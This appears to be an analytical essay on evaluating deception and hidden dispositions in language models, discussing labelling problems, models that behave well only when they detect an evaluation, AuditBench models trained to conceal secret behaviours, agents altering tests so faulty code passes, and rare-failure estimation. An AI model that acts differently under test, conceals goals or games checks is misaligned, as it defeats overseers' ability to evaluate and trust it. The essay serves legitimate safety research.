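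Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such instructions in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that the question was leading, and the models may not have assessed plausibility before being asked.

In another test, a user poses a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong letter looks like a lie told to prevent harm. But Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. That is closer to an awkward refusal than to deception. (The test came from an early version of a data set whose designers have since toned it down.)

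The third obstacle is that a prompt may change what a model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to establish what a model believes, then count any contradiction in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and found it very hard to get it to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

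They use "belief" in a modest sense, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. Such predictions normally depend on desires as well as beliefs. Someone watching a hungry animal can guess what it wants and infer from its actions what it believes, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. A model that only produces text also takes no separate actions to compare with its words. A coding agent provides more evidence, because the changes it makes to a program can contradict its report of them.

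### Five ways around the missing labels

Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception, since known falsehoods are easier to produce. But they would still have to establish that the model's statement contradicts its beliefs, and decide whether a line of fiction counts as false.

They could also take labels from the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The label is fairly reliable when a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, but wrong when the model deceives without writing this down. A detector that merely searches the reasoning for words about misleading people could therefore get a perfect score while missing unwritten deception. Smith and colleagues thought this approach was sound for 2025 models, which could do little complicated planning without writing it out. They expected it to become less reliable as models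 do more reasoning internally.

Even when researchers train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it, they still have to check whether it acquired the belief, because training shapes what the model does and may not give it the belief. The better the model hides the belief, the harder this is to check. Researchers can partly solve this problem by choosing beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model can learn to think that the user is a woman and to deny it when asked, while its advice still reflects the belief.

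Studying deception "in the wild", during ordinary tasks, avoids the artificial scenarios but leaves more possible explanations for each incident. A detector trained on simple cases of deception might generalize to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could show that it had, and a company is unlikely to delay a product because of an unvalidated alarm. They do not claim that the detector would fail.

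I find their argument about labels convincing, but a developer can still pursue a less ambitious target. The developer can define a harmful behaviour, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes, and check a detector against recorded cases without deciding what the model intended. Smith and colleagues also see value in this. Such a check does not show how the detector would perform on a model that is trying to avoid detection.

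### What passing a test can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a behavioural test can leave two different kinds of system indistinguishable. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
2. A system may respond to cues that indicate whether it is being evaluated.
3. There are two systems that behave identically in every situation the test covers and differently elsewhere.

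The two systems are then observationally equivalent, so no rule based on the test results can tell them apart.

The theorem depends most on its third assumption, that the troublesome pair exists. It does not establish how often training produces a system that behaves well only under test, but Santos-Grueiro shows that this can happen. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced a model that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the signal was implicit.

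Passing a test is still evidence, because it rules out systems that would have failed. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a 5 per cent chance of misbehaving openly, and a 5 per cent chance of misbehaving only outside tests. If it passes a test that catches all open misbehaviour, the chance that it is aligned rises to 94.7 per cent. But the odds that it is aligned rather than misbehaving only outside tests remain 18 to 1, however many more tests of the same kind it passes.

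Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in use. Let *I* be the mutual information between the cues a system receives and its setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether the system is being tested or used. If the two settings are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*).

His illustration is an agent that must cross lava by a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. With natural logarithms, *I* is 0.216, so the limit is 0.66. The largest difference actually possible is 0.5, which occurs when an agent behaves well whenever there are guardrails and badly whenever there are none. If guardrails were missing from only 1 per cent of bridges in use, the limit would fall to 0.08 and the largest possible difference to 0.01.

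Making tests resemble real use therefore helps even if a system is trying to tell them apart. If the cues did not distinguish tests from real use, the tests would be a random sample of real use, and estimating the failure rate would again be like estimating *p* from repeated trials. A sample can still miss a failure that happens once in a million uses.

### Changing the evidence and running the test again

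A similar proof concerns AI systems that analyse scientific data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ask whether a correct answer came from the supplied data or from the system's prior knowledge. They call an answer *evidence-grounded* if it would change appropriately when the evidence changed. For any single run, one can imagine a second agent that behaves identically on the same data but would ignore any change to them. An evaluator who sees only that run must give both agents the same score.

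This proof assumes that the evaluator sees no runs on other data and knows nothing that would rule out the second agent. The first assumption is easy to drop. Zhang and Li edited the data files to remove the evidence for an answer or make it point to a different one, then reran the agents. They counted an answer as grounded only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and matched the altered evidence when it pointed to a different answer.

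On 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, agents using Anthropic's Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time. They were right 83 per cent of the time without any data, and only 41 per cent of their answers met a stricter standard. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data, but it received full marks for naming that gene anyway because it was the only plausible option left.

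Prior knowledge seems to explain part of this. On ten of the tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58 to 93 per cent. The sample is small, and an agent could follow these particular edits and ignore others. But the experiment tests whether agents follow the evidence, which no number of ordinary runs could settle.

It is harder to test whether a system behaves well only when someone is watching. The evaluator has to create a situation in which nobody seems to be watching, and cannot be sure that the deception worked.

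### Success on models with a known secret

Researchers can get around the missing labels with a known-truth test, in which they train models to have a hidden trait and then test whether an auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. They borrowed several techniques from Marks and colleagues (2025) and aimed to provide many more test models than the handful in earlier work.

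Half of the models were trained on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. All of them were then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and then made ten guesses about its secret. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

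| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Another model's help in writing many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model's help in getting the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model's help in choosing opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
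| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auditor could also hold an ordinary conversation in every case, and some tools made its performance worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the auditor seldom used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. Testing the tool without the auditor would not detect these problems.

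Like mean square error, these percentages are averages over hypothetical cases, so they depend on the mix of cases. The best tool succeeded in about 85 per cent of audits of the models trained on documents. Those were half of the 56 models, so its rate on the models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31 per cent. With nine demonstration models for every document model, the tool's overall rate would have been about 37 per cent, and with the opposite mix, about 79 per cent. Nobody knows whether either mix resembles the models whose hidden traits arise by accident.

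Hidden dispositions that arise naturally may be harder to detect than those planted for a test. Smith and colleagues suspect that many models trained to misbehave have only learned a reflex. A model that acquired a goal during ordinary training might conceal it more flexibly. But it might also be easier to catch if nobody had trained it to resist questioning.

The success rates also do not measure how often the auditor would falsely report a secret in an ordinary model, because all 56 models have a secret. With ten guesses, it could suggest a secret for almost any model.

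I would still take a poor result seriously. An auditor that misses two thirds of the secrets in models built to test it gives little reassurance when it finds nothing in a real model. A good result supports a weaker conclusion, but that conclusion becomes stronger if the result holds across several training methods.

### Predicted and observed behaviour in use

A developer can also predict how often a model will misbehave after release and compare the prediction with the observed rate. A predictivist would choose this criterion, which doesn't depend on artificial models or hidden intentions. It works well for faults that are common and easy to recognize.

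Judging predictions of rare failures requires a long record and reliable monitoring. Suppose one evaluator predicts a failure in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and another predicts 1 in every million. Over a million conversations, they expect 100 failures and 1 failure respectively, so a complete record would easily show which was closer. But if monitoring catches only 1 failure in 100, the first evaluator would expect it to catch only one. Even if that evaluator is exactly right, there is a 37 per cent chance that monitoring catches none, which would make the wrong prediction look more accurate.

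Successful deception is especially likely to go unrecorded. Judging estimates against recorded failures would then favour those that are too low, just as using arrest records would if they omitted uncaught offenders, and a longer record would not correct the bias. Developers also change their models when they find a problem, so they may never learn how often the original version would have failed.

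In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing tests are likely to predict behaviour in use. They reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. Three of the researchers independently rated how well each study measured the property, how well it covered the property's full range, and how well it would apply outside the experiment. No study got the top rating on the last criterion.

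They therefore rated the evidence for most of the properties, including strategic deception, as only "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the properties are unlikely. The studies covered models released up to the middle of 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models.

The ratings involve judgement too. For situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognize a test, the overall verdict was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". An evaluator using these ratings to decide whether models can tell tests from real use would therefore get an answer that depended on the scoring rule.

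Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests and monitoring after release, but they see limits to both. A fully realistic test of whether a system can escape human control might be too dangerous to run. After the most severe failures, people might be unable to detect what had happened, trace it to the system, or recover from it. A criterion that depends on observing such failures would therefore give its result too late.

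### The expected cost of a release decision

A company must decide whether to release a model before it has a record of the model's failures. It can judge an audit by the expected loss from the decisions the audit leads to. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden disposition, and it assigns a loss of 100 to releasing a dangerous model and 1 to withholding a safe one. Without an audit, the expected loss is 2 from releasing the model and 0.98 from withholding it, so the company should withhold it.

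Now suppose that an audit wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, and that the company releases the model only if the audit does not flag it. Assume also that the audit catches dangerous dispositions as often as the best AuditBench tool found hidden behaviours:

| If real dispositions resemble those of | Share caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on demonstrations | 31% | 1.48 |
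| The whole benchmark | 58% | 0.94 |
| Models trained on documents | 85% | 0.40 |

In the first case, the company would do better to ignore the audit and withhold the model, at a loss of 0.98. In the last case, the audit cuts the expected loss by more than half, even though the audit is the same in all three cases. The company cares about the loss from its decision, but to calculate that loss it needs to know how well results on built models carry over to natural ones.

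It also needs numbers for the initial probability and the harm. If releasing a dangerous model carried a loss of 200 instead of 100, the better decision in the middle case would be to withhold the model even after a clean audit. People who agree about the audit can therefore disagree about the release. Later events may not show who was right, because a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years and a safe one may be blamed for an accident it did not cause.

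If the company withholds the model, it learns even less. Nobody will observe how much harm, if any, a public release would have caused, so the decision cannot be scored like a forecast, even if it was right. Courts face the same problem with defendants they do not release on bail.

A limited release to a few users gives some evidence at lower risk. It helps with failures that are fairly common and stay small, but a system that behaves well until it has wider access would pass.

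### Losses for rare failures

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, squared error, the usual loss function, can rank estimates of its probability badly. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses, and one evaluator estimates the rate as 1 in a million while another estimates it as 1 in 1,000. Their squared errors are about 0.00000001 and 0.0000008, so the first estimate scores better by a factor of about 80, even though it is too low by a factor of 100 and the second is too high by a factor of only 10.

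Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore used a different loss. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate, the loss is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

This gives a loss of about 94 for the estimate of 1 in a million and 1.4 for the estimate of 1 in 1,000. It is the *v*/*s* loss for estimating a variance, here called the Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton chose it because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities and is a proper scoring rule, the usual name for a consistent scoring function when the forecast is a probability.

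It can therefore also be used with recorded outcomes. Without the terms that do not contain *q*, an estimate scores 1/*q* + ln *q* for each failure and ln *q* for each use without one. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the two estimates' scores differ by 93 on average, which is also the difference between 94.4 and 1.4.

The squared difference between the logarithms of *p* and *q* also depends only on the ratio, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The estimate that minimizes the expected squared difference in logarithms is 1 in 10,000, whereas the Itakura–Saito loss leads to the average rate, about 1 in 2,000. Many such systems, run a million times each, would be expected to average about 505 failures per system, but an estimate of 1 in 10,000 implies only 100.

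To test estimators, Wu and Hilton needed cases where the true probability was known. They fed three small language models random text of eight kinds, such as computer code or Spanish words. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 possible next words or word fragments with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the values they treated as true were rough estimates for the rarest outputs.

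Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, in which even the most common of these outputs would appear less than once on average. If an output never appears in 65,536 runs, the rule *x*/*n* gives zero and its loss is infinite. The rule (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which adds one success and one failure, avoids the infinite loss by giving 1 in 65,538. But it gives this estimate however rare the output is, so its loss is 0.08 if the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and 8.6 if it is 1 in a billion.

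*Importance sampling* is a family of methods that test inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely, then correct for that choice. If a failure occurs half the time when a certain word appears, never occurs otherwise, and the word appears in one input in a million, then testing inputs with that word quickly gives an estimate of 1 in 2 million. But someone has to find the word first. *Activation extrapolation* uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often it would reach a state that produces the rare output. One version splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

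Importance sampling did better in these experiments, and both approaches beat a fixed guess. But many methods often estimated exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities before scoring them. They left the output being scored out of the fit, which makes the comparison fair. Someone estimating the failure rate of a real system would have no known probabilities for fitting the formula.

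### Choosing how much worse it is to underestimate

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero. In the notation above, it is

∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*

with the integral running from *p* to *q*. The small number ε keeps the result finite, and α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If ε is zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, guessing too low by some factor costs the same as guessing too high by that factor.

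For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, with ε at zero and the losses scaled so that only the ratio matters, the two evaluators' estimates score as follows:

| α | Estimate of 1 in a million | Estimate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 16.2 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 94.4 | 1.40 |

All three losses score the true rate better than any other estimate, but they don't all rank these two wrong estimates in the same order. The choice of loss also changed the ranking when Parulekar and Liu compared real estimators on Wu and Hilton's test cases. At α = 1.5, their own method, which also uses internal activity, did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. At α = 2, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing the loss to suit the use. Someone checking for catastrophic failures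 may prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, while someone with limited time to investigate alarms may not.

The finite penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. At α = 2, Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. The penalty is then about 3,000 if the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 30 million if it is 1 in 100,000. One estimate of zero for a more common output can therefore outweigh thousands for the rarest outputs. Making the loss finite allows a comparison, but the result may mostly reflect which outputs were given estimates of zero.

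These experiments concern single words or fragments from small models, and a developer could simply block a dangerous word. Later work studies more realistic failures. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a model's full response to a particular request is harmful. The method collects responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the original. Jones and colleagues (2025) instead use a smaller set of requests to forecast how the risk will grow with the number of requests. Researchers can check these forecasts against a larger set, provided they can recognize the failures.

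Wu and Hilton also suggest that estimating small probabilities could help detect hidden dispositions. An evaluator could define a distribution of inputs that gives some probability, however small, to anything the system might meet after release, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. The evaluator would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the system could not meet the definition by accident. Unlike a behavioural test, an estimate based on the system's internal activity would not require the evaluator to find an input that triggers the behaviour. No one has shown that this works for a large model.

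### Errors that nobody can predict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has looked for a standard that such estimates could meet when nobody can compute the true value. Its researchers study *heuristic estimators*, hypothetical programs that take a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and return a best guess. They propose that a heuristic estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, since it could use any such prediction to improve its estimate.

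One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any roots are calculated, a sensible estimate is 4.5 for each of the twenty digits, or 90 in total. If the first digit turns out to be 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5. The estimator's prediction of its own estimate after the next digit is known should also be 90.5. A higher prediction would mean that the current estimate should already have been higher.

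ARC calls this property *iterated estimation*. Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement is

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′)

A program could meet this requirement by recognizing questions about its own later estimates and answering them with its current one, without being any good at estimating anything else.

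A second version tests the errors against a range of real problems. Choose a distribution of quantities *Y*, an estimator *f*, and some feature *X* that might help predict the error. The estimator is *accurate* with respect to *X* if

E[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*))*X*] = 0

This has a direct connection with mean square error. Adding *cX* to the estimate changes the mean square error by

*c*²E[*X*²] − 2*c*E[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*))*X*]

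Adding some multiple of *X* would improve the estimate if and only if the second expectation is not zero.

In the ten-trial example, suppose the success rates of many machines are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among machines with *x* successes, the true rate differs from *x*/10 by (5 − *x*)/60 on average. After seven successes, *x*/10 is too high by 0.033 on average, and anyone who knows the distribution can predict this. The estimate (*x* + 1)/12 has an average error of zero for every *x*. With a different distribution of machines, it would have predictable errors too, so applying the standard requires choosing a distribution, much like choosing a prior.

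ARC eventually rejected this version. For some simple problems, two estimates are each easy to compute, but finding the weights that combine them accurately is as hard as problems for which no efficient method is known. In another problem, the accurate combination can be negative even though the quantity being estimated is a sum of products of non-negative numbers and so cannot be negative. A natural formula avoids the negative values but fails the accuracy test. ARC did not settle how to state the principle properly, and later turned to modelling the internal activity of neural networks directly.

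Unpredictable errors can also be large. Without calculating any roots, the best estimate for the sum of the digits is 90, but the true sum could be much higher or lower. Similarly, an estimator could assign a low probability to a model failing catastrophically, with no predictable error given the arguments it had, because none of them involved the input that triggers the failure.
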